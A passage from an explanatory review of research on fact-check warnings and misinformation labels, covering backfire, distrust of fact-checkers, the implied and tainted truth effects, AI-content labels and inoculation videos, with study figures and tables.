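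The result came from only 33 conservatives, and a second experiment did not replicate it. In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler gave 197 students a simplified story and a simpler question about the weapons, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. Nyhan and Reifler suggested reasons for the change, such as the simpler wording and a nationwide fall in the share of Republicans who still believed in the weapons. They also attributed the story to either The New York Times or Fox News. The choice of outlet made no detectable difference in this experiment or in parallel ones on tax cuts and stem cell research, although hostility to the source should have made conservatives resist The New York Times more. Across their four experiments, Nyhan and Reifler did report several instances of backfire.

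Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect on a much larger scale. In an early draft, they had shown 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics, according to Poynter (2016), a journalism institute. Belief in the false claim rose on only one topic, Iraq's weapons, and that result depended on how they phrased the correction. The later version covered 52 topics and more than 10,000 people. Corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the topics among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks. Flynn and Li report in their summary of the study, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, that it found no backfire in any experiment and that the corrections drew on a neutral government source. The study is therefore good evidence that people accept facts that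 embarrass their own side, but weaker evidence that they accept facts from a source they dislike.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no backlash in three large survey experiments either, even where theory predicted it. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the published article, but none affects this conclusion.

Nyhan has since argued in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* that researchers should worry less about preventing backfire and more about making corrections work better. False beliefs typically last for years after a debunking. Nyhan proposes stopping claims from becoming attached to group identities and reducing the cues from politicians and the media that reinforce them.

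### Martel and Rand's 21 experiments

Wood and Porter sorted people by ideology, which is only a rough guide to whom they trust. Martel and Rand measured trust in fact-checkers directly, with eight questions first tested on 1,000 social media users. Besides predicting opinions, the answers helped to predict whether a person would choose to see warning labels in a later task.

MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, whether the fact-checking organisation leaned left or right. Republicans who knew more about how news is made, did better on reasoning tests and had better web skills trusted fact-checkers even less, but these traits made no difference to Democrats' trust.

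Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments in 2021 and 2022 with 14,133 Americans. In ten, participants rated how accurate headlines were, and in eleven, they rated how willing they were to share them. Each participant saw a politically balanced mix of true and false headlines, numbering 12, 24 or 36 depending on the experiment. A randomly chosen group saw warnings like Facebook's on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no warnings.

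| Effect of the warnings on false headlines | All participants | Participants who most distrusted fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 27.6% lower | 12.9% lower |
| Willingness to share | 24.7% lower | 16.7% lower |

Distrust roughly halved the effect on belief and cut the effect on sharing by about a third. MIT Sloan reports that the warnings worked even among the quarter of participants with the least trust, and that Martel and Rand saw no sign that they backfired.

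Converting these results into rough likelihood ratios makes them easier to compare with the formal models. Suppose people give an unlabelled false headline a 40% chance of being true. A fall of 27.6% takes that to 29%. A Bayesian would respond this way if they thought fact-checkers labelled true headlines about 0.6 times as often as false ones. A fall of 12.9% takes it to 35%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.8. Ines, with a ratio of 0.125, would have dropped to 8%. On these assumptions, even the average participant treated a fact-checker's warning as fairly weak evidence, and the most distrustful were much closer to Tomas than to Ruth.

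Inattention may explain some of this weakness. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, about 90% of the people who saw warnings remembered seeing some, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one.

The group would also show an average reduction if most distrustful people lowered their belief and a few raised it. Martel and Rand's results therefore rule out backfire as the usual response of distrustful people, but some could still respond like Ruth.

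The conditions also favoured the labels. Every warning was correct, so the distrustful participants never caught the labeller in a mistake or saw it hide something true. They gave their ratings in the same session, and a drop in belief measured then may not last. Finally, the warnings came from professional fact-checkers, not from a government denying a rumour about itself.

### When the source or the reader's party mattered

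Other researchers have had less success with labels. In *Twitter's Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022) tested a version of the "disputed" tag that Twitter used around the 2020 US elections. They recruited 318 Americans, split about evenly among Democrats, Republicans and Independents, to rate 30 headlines laid out as tweets. Ten headlines were true, ten were false with a tag, and ten were false without one.

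Democrats, Republicans and Independents all found tagged false headlines about as accurate as untagged ones. Democrats were less willing to share a false headline if it had a tag, but Republicans were equally willing with or without one. Lees and colleagues group Independents with Democrats, although the tag's effect on willingness to share was not statistically significant for Independents.

Lees and colleagues also suspected that the tags made belief more partisan. Republicans rated the tagged falsehoods as more accurate than Democrats did, whereas the parties hardly differed on the untagged ones. But every participant saw the tags on the same ten headlines, so the gap could have arisen because those ten happened to appeal more to Republicans. They also had not planned the party comparisons in advance.

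This study is weak evidence that labels fail. The estimated effect on belief was close to zero, but its reported significance level implies a margin of error of more than a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a useful effect. The tag's wording may also explain the result, since people already expect political claims to be disputed. Martel and Rand's warnings, which resembled Facebook's, went further than calling a claim disputed.

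In *Source Matters?*, Wang and Feldman (2025) varied the source of corrective tags on false tweets in a February 2022 survey experiment. Most participants paid little attention to the source. Tags from a source on the participant's own political side worked no better, but tags from the other side, or from Twitter itself, were less persuasive, especially among Democrats. Republicans held more false beliefs whoever issued the tag. Bonomi also found that arguments about trade were less persuasive when they came from the other side, but no more persuasive when they came from a person's own side.

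The platform also did badly as a labeller in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*. The experiment showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, half of them false, and attributed the warnings to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Participants first said how competent, well-meaning and honest they thought news organizations and social media companies were.

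Every kind of warning worked on people who thought well of news organizations, and none worked better than the others. Among people who did not think well of them, warnings from fact-checkers and other users lowered trust in false posts by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Warnings from the platform had no statistically significant effect on this group or on people who distrusted social media companies. The participants' politics made no reliable difference to which warnings worked.

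In 2025, Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States, citing concerns that they were politically biased. Lee, Seo and colleagues had already collected data on how such perceived bias affects fact-checkers' warnings for their paper *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025). They randomly assigned 110 liberals and 106 conservatives to three groups. One group read about a liberal "Blue Fact-Checker" who often called conservative politicians' statements false. Another read about a conservative "Red Fact-Checker" who often called liberal politicians' statements false. The third saw no fact-checker. Everyone then rated the accuracy of real and fake headlines from 1 to 7. The warnings from Blue and Red had the same wording.

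| Average accuracy rating of fake headlines | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from the participant's side | Fact-checker from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines that favoured the participant's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Headlines that favoured the other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

People gave up flattering falsehoods almost as readily when an openly hostile fact-checker corrected them as when a friendly one did. The model by Radkani and colleagues would suggest a worse result for an authority so biased against the reader's side.

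The bottom row fits the model better. When a fake headline favoured the side that readers opposed, only a fact-checker from that side lowered their rating of it significantly. Such a fact-checker had a motive to keep quiet, just as Fox News had one when it called Arizona for Biden. The effect came mainly from conservatives, who lowered their rating of pro-liberal falsehoods from 2.45 to 1.73 when Blue debunked them. However, the groups had 38 people each, and liberals showed no equivalent response to Red.

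Participants also had a reason to forgive the fact-checker's bias. They had read that it was one-sided, but then saw it flag all six fake headlines, three of which favoured liberals and three conservatives. This was true whichever fact-checker they had. Blue and Red were also fictional, so a real fact-checker with the same reputation could do worse if people had resented it for years.

The experiments consistently found that distrust can weaken a label's effect, sometimes until it is undetectable. None found that a label made distrustful people as a group believe a false claim more. The findings on party differ. Lees and colleagues found that Republicans were the resistant group, Wang and Feldman found that Democrats were the most put off by the wrong source, and Lee and colleagues found that conservatives responded especially well to one hostile fact-checker.

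### Why distrustful people still respond

Martel and Rand offered several explanations for the gap between what people say about fact-checkers and how they respond to warnings, but did not test them. The other experiments can help check predictions that follow from three of these explanations.

Party loyalty can explain at most part of Republicans' greater distrust of fact-checkers. If Republicans mostly repeat their leaders' complaints, those who follow politics and news most closely should complain most, and Republicans who knew more about the news did distrust fact-checkers more. Republicans also distrusted right-leaning fact-checkers, which looks more like a reaction to the term "fact-checker" than a considered judgment of bias. But knowledgeable people may also have better reasons for distrust. The complaints were also more than talk, since they predicted who would choose to see warnings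 and how much the warnings would change a person's beliefs.

Fear for one's reputation should affect sharing more than belief, because friends see what a person shares but only a researcher sees an accuracy rating. Across all participants, warnings reduced sharing slightly less than belief, but among the most distrustful they reduced sharing more (16.7%) than belief (12.9%). In an earlier analysis of 15,983 participants, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel similarly found that distrust weakened the effect on belief but found no evidence that it weakened the effect on sharing.

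That is roughly what would happen if distrustful people partly ignored the warning in private but were reluctant to share something publicly labelled. The comparison is loose, since some experiments measured belief and others measured sharing, and the Republicans in the study by Lees and colleagues were as willing to share tagged falsehoods as untagged ones. Concern for reputation also doesn't easily explain why accuracy ratings fell at all in an online survey, unless participants cared what the researchers thought of them.

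*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* found that among people with a low opinion of news organizations, a warning attributed to AI lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, more than twice as much as one attributed to fact-checkers. These readers were reacting to the issuer as well as to the prompt to look again. If the warning had worked only by making them read more closely and notice for themselves that a headline was absurd, it should have worked equally well whoever issued it.

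Closer reading may still explain why warnings have some effect on people who distrust the labeller. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, warnings lowered ratings most for fake headlines that favoured the participant's own side, which people had presumably examined least critically. However, ratings of the other side's fake headlines were already low and had less room to fall. Lees and colleagues expected their tags to help unreflective people most, by slowing them down, but found no level of reflectiveness at which the tags lowered belief. A researcher could test the idea more directly by asking some participants to read the headline carefully, without giving a verdict. If distrustful people responded to this request as much as to a fact-checker's warning, the verdict would be adding nothing for them.

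### What debunking does to the debunker's reputation

Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn tested whether readers trust journalists less for debunking a claim than for confirming one, as Dolan reports in *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* (2024). They asked 691 people how likely each of eight political and economic claims was to be true, including one about fentanyl's share of overdose deaths. Each person then read a real fact-check that confirmed or debunked one of the claims, and rated how much they distrusted its author.

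Participants distrusted journalists who debunked claims more than journalists who confirmed them. Conservatives were more distrustful overall, but liberals also preferred journalists who confirmed claims. A second study found the same preference with marketing claims, such as whether a food came from humane sources, and without calling the articles fact-checks. Trust was fairly high in general, so participants distrusted debunkers only in comparison with confirmers.

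Even people who suspected that a claim was false were warier of a journalist who debunked it. The formal models predict this reaction from believers like Karim, but not from doubters like Lena. Participants found debunkings more surprising than confirmations, wanted more evidence for them, and were more inclined to think that the journalist was exploiting the issue. Stein attributes this to people holding negative statements in general to a higher standard and doubting the motives of those who make them. If so, a labeller that only issues warnings is at a disadvantage, because readers never see it confirm anything.

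Dolan describes no group that read a neutral article, so the comparison cannot show whether debunking lowers trust or confirmation raises it. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) reports two preregistered experiments in Chile, with control groups and 1,472 participants in total, that tested whether fact-checks increase or reduce distrust of journalists and the media. The fact-checks corrected beliefs about equally well in every format, but the improvement had a drawback.

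The format of a fact-check may affect how readers see the fact-checker's motives. In *Beyond Belief Correction*, some of the 752 Dutch participants read a conventional fact-check of a health claim, which repeated the claim, and others read a "truth sandwich", which puts accurate information before and after the falsehood. Readers of the truth sandwich thought better of the fact-checkers' intentions, but the format failed to correct the false belief.

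Explaining the verdict looks more promising. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated the trustworthiness of expert warnings without an explanation at 0.59 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of written notes explaining what was wrong with the post at 0.63. The explanations raised trust less among Trump supporters, the more sceptical group. They rated the notes at 0.58, only slightly above the 0.56 they gave fact-checks overall, while Biden supporters rated the notes at 0.68.

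### What it costs to admit an error

Every labeller will sometimes be wrong and must decide whether to admit it. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues studied this decision for a news outlet in *The Corrections Dilemma*. They showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The story was based on a real one that CBC and The New York Times had retracted after doubts about their source. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from CBC, a message from an outside critic, both, or neither. The table gives the change relative to people who saw neither, on four-point scales.

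| Message in the second feed | Accuracy of belief about the story | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| The critic's message | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| CBC's retraction, then the critic's message | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| The critic's message, then CBC's retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction greatly reduced belief in the false story. With no further message, 63% of participants thought it accurate that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner, compared with 19% after the retraction. Trust fell slightly, and some loss is reasonable when an outlet has just revealed that it published a false story.

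The critic's message alone reduced trust in CBC somewhat, so staying silent would not have fully protected it. Issuing its retraction before the critic spoke gave CBC no measurable advantage over issuing it afterwards. People who saw both messages ended up with less accurate beliefs than people who saw only the retraction. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the critic's message diluted the retraction or confused readers. The experiment does not show that outside critics are always less convincing, because the critic only questioned the reliability of the source, whereas CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short.

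CBC lost the most trust among people who already trusted the media most. People who distrust an outlet have less trust to lose, and may not be surprised to hear that it made a mistake. A labeller that admits an error may therefore lose more trust among its supporters than among its opponents. Freitag and colleagues studied one obscure story from a broadcaster that few Americans know, and a mistake on a partisan subject could divide readers differently. They also did not test withdrawn labels, such as those Meta removed from posts about the Kyiv fire.

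Dobbs, Butler and Swire-Thompson (2026), in *The differential consequences of correcting misinformation for high and low credibility sources*, also tested whether trusted sources have more to lose. Their participants read about a doctor or a politician who had said something inaccurate, and rated the speaker's credibility before and after a correction. In one experiment the correction hurt doctors more than politicians, as the CBC result would suggest, but in another it hurt both equally. In the latter experiment, credibility fell furthest when the speaker had been inaccurate on purpose. A labeller whose critics already accuse it of bias will therefore lose more trust over an honest mistake if readers think it was deliberate. Hedging in case of mistakes can also reduce a labeller's credibility, because participants found speakers who were unsure of their information less credible even before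 the correction.

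## Experiments on what warnings do to belief in true and unlabelled information

Nearly all the results so far concern false headlines that carried a warning. Most of what people read online is true and has no label. If a warning makes readers slightly more doubtful or more trusting of everything else, that side effect could matter more than the change in belief about the labelled headline.

### General warnings and specific ones

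Hoes and colleagues tested whether common measures against misinformation make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. Between August and October 2022, they recruited 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Everyone outside the control group read two posts on a mock Facebook site, both from one of six categories. Some fact-checks focused on a false claim, and others on the person or outlet behind it. Media literacy tips explained how to spot either fake news or biased news. News coverage of misinformation came with or without a reminder that misinformation is not widespread. Hoes and colleagues had proposed focusing on the claim, teaching about bias and adding the reminder as ways to avoid side effects.

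Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones from 1 to 4. The table gives the change in their ratings relative to the control group, with a dash where the difference was not statistically significant.

| Posts | US, false claims | US, true claims | Poland, false claims | Poland, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing the source | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
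| Fact-check stressing the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on bias | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| Coverage without the reminder | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| Coverage with the reminder | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In the United States, only the fact-checks improved discernment. Coverage without the reminder lowered belief in false and true claims by almost the same amount, so readers became more doubtful without getting better at telling the two apart. In Poland, that coverage worsened discernment, and no other kind of post clearly changed it.

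None of the posts had a statistically significant effect in Hong Kong, although the estimates pointed in similar directions. Only 9% of the participants there were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two samples. Hoes and colleagues suggest that younger people may already have had more experience with corrections.

Most of the posts did not affect trust in institutions such as journalists, scientists and the government in any of the three places. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the useful ones. A single exposure therefore seems to do little lasting damage. But many social media users, unlike the participants, see warnings week after week.

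The redesigned posts did no better than the ordinary ones, perhaps because more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the difference. In the Polish results, the paper reports a mean of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 1.11 for belief in false claims, but ratings from 1 to 4 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.84. Either those figures or the description of the scale must be wrong.

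Clayton, Blair and colleagues compared general warnings with specific ones in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*. In May 2017, they showed 2,561 Americans six false headlines and three true ones. Some participants first read a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Some saw tags on four of the false headlines, saying that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact disputed them or rated them false.

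Participants who saw neither a general warning nor a tag rated false headlines as at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. "Disputed" tags cut this to 19% and "Rated false" tags to 16%, and neither tag measurably lowered belief in true headlines. The general warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points on a four-point scale and ratings of true ones by 0.12. Both effects are small and the difference between them could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the general warning helped participants tell true headlines from false ones.

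People who saw "Rated false" tags believed true headlines about as much with the general warning as without it. The tags may have shown them which headlines the warning was about, but the experiment did not test this.

Doubt may also be less general than it looks. Thorson (2024) reports in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* that most news coverage of misinformation blames social media. In two experiments, such coverage lowered people's trust in news on social media but raised their trust in print news.

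Seeing many falsehoods can reduce trust even without a warning. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) varied the share of false headlines shown to 2,735 participants from 17% to 83%, and trust in the news fell as the share rose. In the studies by Hoes and colleagues and Clayton and colleagues, the warned and unwarned groups rated the same claims, so the mix of true and false claims cannot by itself explain their results.

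### What a missing label implies

Ines thinks the government labels 80% of false rumours and 10% of true ones, so when a rumour has no label, she raises her belief in it from 0.60 to 0.87. Out of 100 rumours, she expects 60 to be true. She expects the government to label 6 of the true ones and 32 of the false ones, which leaves 62 without a label. Of those, 54 are true, or 87%.

This is the implied truth effect, and it involves no mistake if Ines is right about how often the government labels true and false rumours. She becomes too confident in 8 false rumours but rightly more confident in 54 true ones. If the government labelled only 8% of false rumours and 1% of true ones, a missing label should raise her belief only to 62%. The danger is that she overestimates how much the government catches. If she believes the higher rates when the lower ones are correct, she will give about 37 of the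 40 false rumours an 87% chance of being true.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put this reasoning into a Bayesian model. In the model, a missing warning raises a reader's belief in a headline, whatever the reader's exact estimates of how often fact-checkers check headlines and how often they get them wrong. This should hold for anyone who thinks fact-checkers are right more often than wrong, but it can't hold for a reader like Ruth, who thinks most labelled claims are true.

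Pennycook and colleagues then tested the prediction on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw Facebook's "disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw no tags gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Those who saw tags gave the tagged false headlines 0.187 and the untagged ones 0.229. They also rated true headlines higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. The increase for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the decrease for tagged ones, and both were small.

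The effect was about as large among people who preferred Donald Trump as among those who preferred Hillary Clinton. Distrust of fact-checkers should weaken the effect, since a reader who distrusts them learns nothing from a missing label. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that distrustful readers draw the inference too.

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing, and told them that Snopes had checked three quarters of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" stamped on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" stamped on three quarters of the true ones.

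| Headlines participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share the unstamped ones, which is called the implied truth effect. Taking a missing stamp as a sign of truth was partly sound, because 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines they saw were true. When "TRUE" stamps were added, the share of participants who thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%, and the effect disappeared.

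Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect, making people less willing to share unstamped headlines, both true and false, than if there had been no stamps at all. Using both stamps was still worthwhile overall in this experiment. Across stamped and unstamped headlines together, people were more willing to share true headlines than false ones by 11 percentage points with no stamps, 23 points with only "FALSE" stamps and 26 points with both. But a platform that verified only a few true posts would leave almost all the others unstamped, and readers might then trust those less.

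Pennycook and colleagues warn that labelling fewer than a third of false headlines could increase average belief in false news and its spread. In the second experiment, a label lowered willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 points, while a missing label raised it by 6.4 points, so the two effects cancel out when 32% of false headlines are labelled. The same calculation for the first experiment gives 21%. Both figures assume that a missing label would reassure people just as much if labels were rare, but Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may be smaller when people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

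Slow checking creates a similar problem. According to a leaked email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, Facebook in 2017 took more than three days to add its tag after fact-checkers had disputed an article. During that time, a false story could seem more credible because other stories had tags and it did not.

The experiment by Clayton and colleagues is inconclusive about the implied truth effect. They estimated that tags raised belief in untagged false headlines by 0.02 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, close to the 0.03 reported in an early version of Pennycook's paper, but their margin of error was too wide to distinguish such a small rise from zero.

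More recent research on AI-generated pictures suggests that readers can draw this inference even from labels that aren't about truth. According to *Unspectacular Feed*'s summary of one experiment, labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims that came with human-made images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of such labels, suggests that this may happen because users misread the label as a verdict on the claim and trust the platform to label every false one. A false story with a genuine photograph would then seem to have been checked because it has no label, even though nobody checked it.

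The same user study found that people believed true claims less when a labelled AI-generated image illustrated them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that people also rated a text about a policy as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI. The label reduced interest in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on support for it or on concern about online misinformation. Altay and Gilardi, whose work *Unspectacular Feed* cites, linked doubts about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done all the work. A label that explained what the AI had done might therefore cause less unwarranted doubt.

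### True news labelled false

The tainted truth effect concerns labels that are themselves wrong, whereas an AI label on a true story can be correct even if readers misunderstand it. Clayton and colleagues trace the idea to eyewitness research, in which people warned about misinformation overcorrected and recognised fewer true details than people who had not been warned.

In April 2017, researchers showed 434 Americans a four-minute video of three members of Congress giving short speeches, followed by a made-up news article about the speeches. One version of the article reported 20 facts from the video accurately, another got 11 of them wrong, and a third was too vague to include them. After reading, some people in each group saw a warning that some of the information in the article was inaccurate. Everyone then took a quiz about the video.

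Readers of the vague article answered 59% of the questions correctly. Readers of the accurate article answered about 75% correctly, but those who then saw the warning, which was false in their case, scored about 69%. The drop was clearest on nine of the facts, where the score fell from 76% to 68%. On the other eleven, it fell by 5 points, which could be chance. Even with the false warning, people remembered more after reading the accurate article than after the vague one.

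False warnings also made people less sure of what they had seen. Among readers of the accurate article, those who got no warning chose "none of the answers are correct" for about 7% of the questions, compared with 15% for those who got one. The warning lowered the article's credibility whichever version people had read.

A correct warning had little more effect than a false one. The inaccurate article lowered scores on the eleven altered facts by 13 points, and the warning restored only 6 of those points, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. Readers could not tell from the warning whether any facts were wrong, or which ones. A label that identified the error would at least let them believe the rest of the article.

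This is modest evidence for the tainted truth effect, because only one of the three comparisons that could have shown it was statistically significant, though all three were in the same direction. The experiment measured memory of a video, which most readers of a wrongly labelled post will not have seen. The warning also came from no named source, so the results cannot show whether people who distrust a labeller are less affected by its mistakes. That question matters for both AI and human labellers.

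### Harm or healthy caution

Not everyone regards lower belief in true claims as harmful. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* points out that reputable outlets sometimes use clickbait and sensationalism. Readers who become slightly less certain of a mostly true headline because it is slanted may be showing healthy scepticism. A drop of a tenth of a point on a four-point scale is also far too small to amount to rejecting the news.

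*Good news or bad news?* reports an experiment in which high school students read a prompt warning them that positive content was more likely to be misinformation. They became much less willing to share false items and slightly less willing to share true ones. The paper calls this trade-off acceptable because misinformation does more harm.

Much of this dispute depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are false. In the American sample of Hoes and colleagues, a fact-check stressing the source lowered belief in each false claim by 0.35 and in each true one by 0.11. If those effects applied to a whole feed, belief in true claims would fall by more in total than belief in false ones once there were more than about three true claims for every false one. If believing a falsehood did ten times as much harm as doubting a truth, the fact-check would do more harm than good only above about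 33 true claims for every false one.

Hoes and colleagues argue that the average person is very unlikely to come across misinformation, so even a small rise in general doubt may do more harm than good. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of measures against health misinformation, cites similar findings about people with no prior exposure to misinformation, for whom an intervention's negative effects may outweigh the benefit of correcting false beliefs. A general warning therefore makes more sense where misinformation is common, as in a group chat full of rumours, than on the front page of a reliable newspaper.

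Whether readers are already too doubtful also matters. In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw no warnings rated the accuracy of true headlines at only 0.53 out of 1 on average. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found excessive doubt mainly about news that favoured the other political side, and no clear sign of it for news that favoured the reader's own. A general warning could therefore increase partisans' already excessive doubt about news that favours the other side.

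But in three studies in the meta-analysis, participants tended to believe too much and were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. These studies collected headlines automatically from news outlets as they appeared, whereas most experiments used falsehoods that fact-checkers had already picked out. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are unusually easy to doubt, in which case the standard experiments overstate how sceptical people are about ordinary news.

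Feedback may reduce unwanted doubt about true information. The health misinformation statement cites research in which people became better at telling true claims from false ones after learning how well they had judged a set of claims. Readers of a labelled feed rarely get such feedback, because a labeller that marks only falsehoods never tells them when they have wrongly doubted something true.

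## Experiments on warnings given in advance

Unlike late labels and general warnings, prebunks are meant to prepare people for a particular claim or trick before they encounter it. Many rely on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. A vaccine contains a weakened virus that trains the body to fight the real one, and McGuire proposed that weak arguments against a person's view could likewise prepare that person to resist stronger ones.

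An inoculation message usually begins with a forewarning that somebody may try to mislead the reader. This is meant to create "threat", which *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* defines as the recognition that one's position is vulnerable to influence. The message also contains a weakened example of the falsehood, such as a brief summary of a rumour or a silly version of a trick, and a refutation that explains what is wrong with it. The example helps readers recognise the falsehood later, and the refutation gives them a reason to reject it.

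Not everything called prebunking has all these parts. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that writers also use the word for simple warnings and labels given in advance.

### Prebunking a claim or a technique

Some prebunks target one claim. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter told all its American users that they might come across false information about voting by mail, and that election experts considered voting by mail safe and secure. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) uses this campaign as an example. Whoever writes such a prebunk has to know which falsehood is coming and get the facts right.

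Writing a new prebunk for every rumour also takes time. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) describes using AI to speed this up by adapting a fixed template to each new election rumour. The team tested the method on 4,293 registered American voters. According to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, they are now working with state officials on chatbots that explain each state's voting rules.

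Other prebunks teach a manipulation technique, such as blaming one group for a complicated problem. Their designers don't need to predict the next rumour or settle what is true, so the prebunks don't tell people what is true either. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that researchers have mostly chosen test posts for using a technique, not for being false. A headline in capital letters about a sick pensioner's terrible treatment in hospital is emotional, but it may be accurate. If technique prebunks teach people to doubt such headlines, they could make some true stories less believable.

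### Videos that teach techniques

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of five animated videos that the researchers made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each video lasts about a minute and a half and covers one manipulation technique, using humorous, non-political examples such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In five experiments with 5,416 Americans in total, participants watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten made-up social media posts. For each post, they were randomly shown either a manipulative version or a neutral version on the same subject.

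The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better each video's viewers were than the control group at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | – |
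| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | – | – |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Participants improved at recognising the techniques much more than they changed which posts they trusted or would share. The effects did not consistently depend on their politics or belief in conspiracies.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, at a cost of about five cents per view. Within a day, some viewers saw a single headline and had to say which manipulation technique it used, if any. They answered correctly about 5% more often than similar users who had not seen the advertisement. All six headlines in the test were manipulative, so it could not have detected whether the videos also led people to see manipulation where there was none.

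A larger study, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), did find that side effect. It tested three videos from a campaign that had reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections, with 19,735 participants aged 45 or over. After watching the 50-second videos, people rated manipulative posts as more manipulative and neutral posts about the same as before, which made them slightly better at telling the two apart (by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations). But when participants had to name the manipulation technique in each post, all the videos, including three 20-second versions, made them more likely to find one in neutral posts that used none.

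The paper's measure of "technique discernment" hides this problem. Biddlestone and colleagues subtracted the share of correct answers on neutral posts from the share of correct answers on manipulative posts. Someone who answered every question correctly would score zero, while someone who saw the technique in every post would get the highest score. All six videos succeeded on this measure. But when the results are converted into percentages using the paper's standard deviations, the short video on quotes and pictures taken out of context made people roughly 10 points better at naming the technique in manipulative posts and roughly 9 points worse at recognising that neutral posts used none.

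Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the answer options may have confused people, because they included techniques that no video had explained. They also point out that ratings of neutral posts did not change. The videos may therefore have made people more inclined to pick a technique from a list without making them more suspicious of neutral posts.

### Better judgment or more "false" answers

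Researchers have also disagreed on this question in the case of *Bad News*, an online game in which players act as a misinformation producer and learn six common techniques. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had 196 people judge 18 fake headlines before and after playing either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. *Bad News* made players better at spotting the fakes and more confident in their judgments. But players would also have spotted more fakes if they had simply become more willing to call any headline false.

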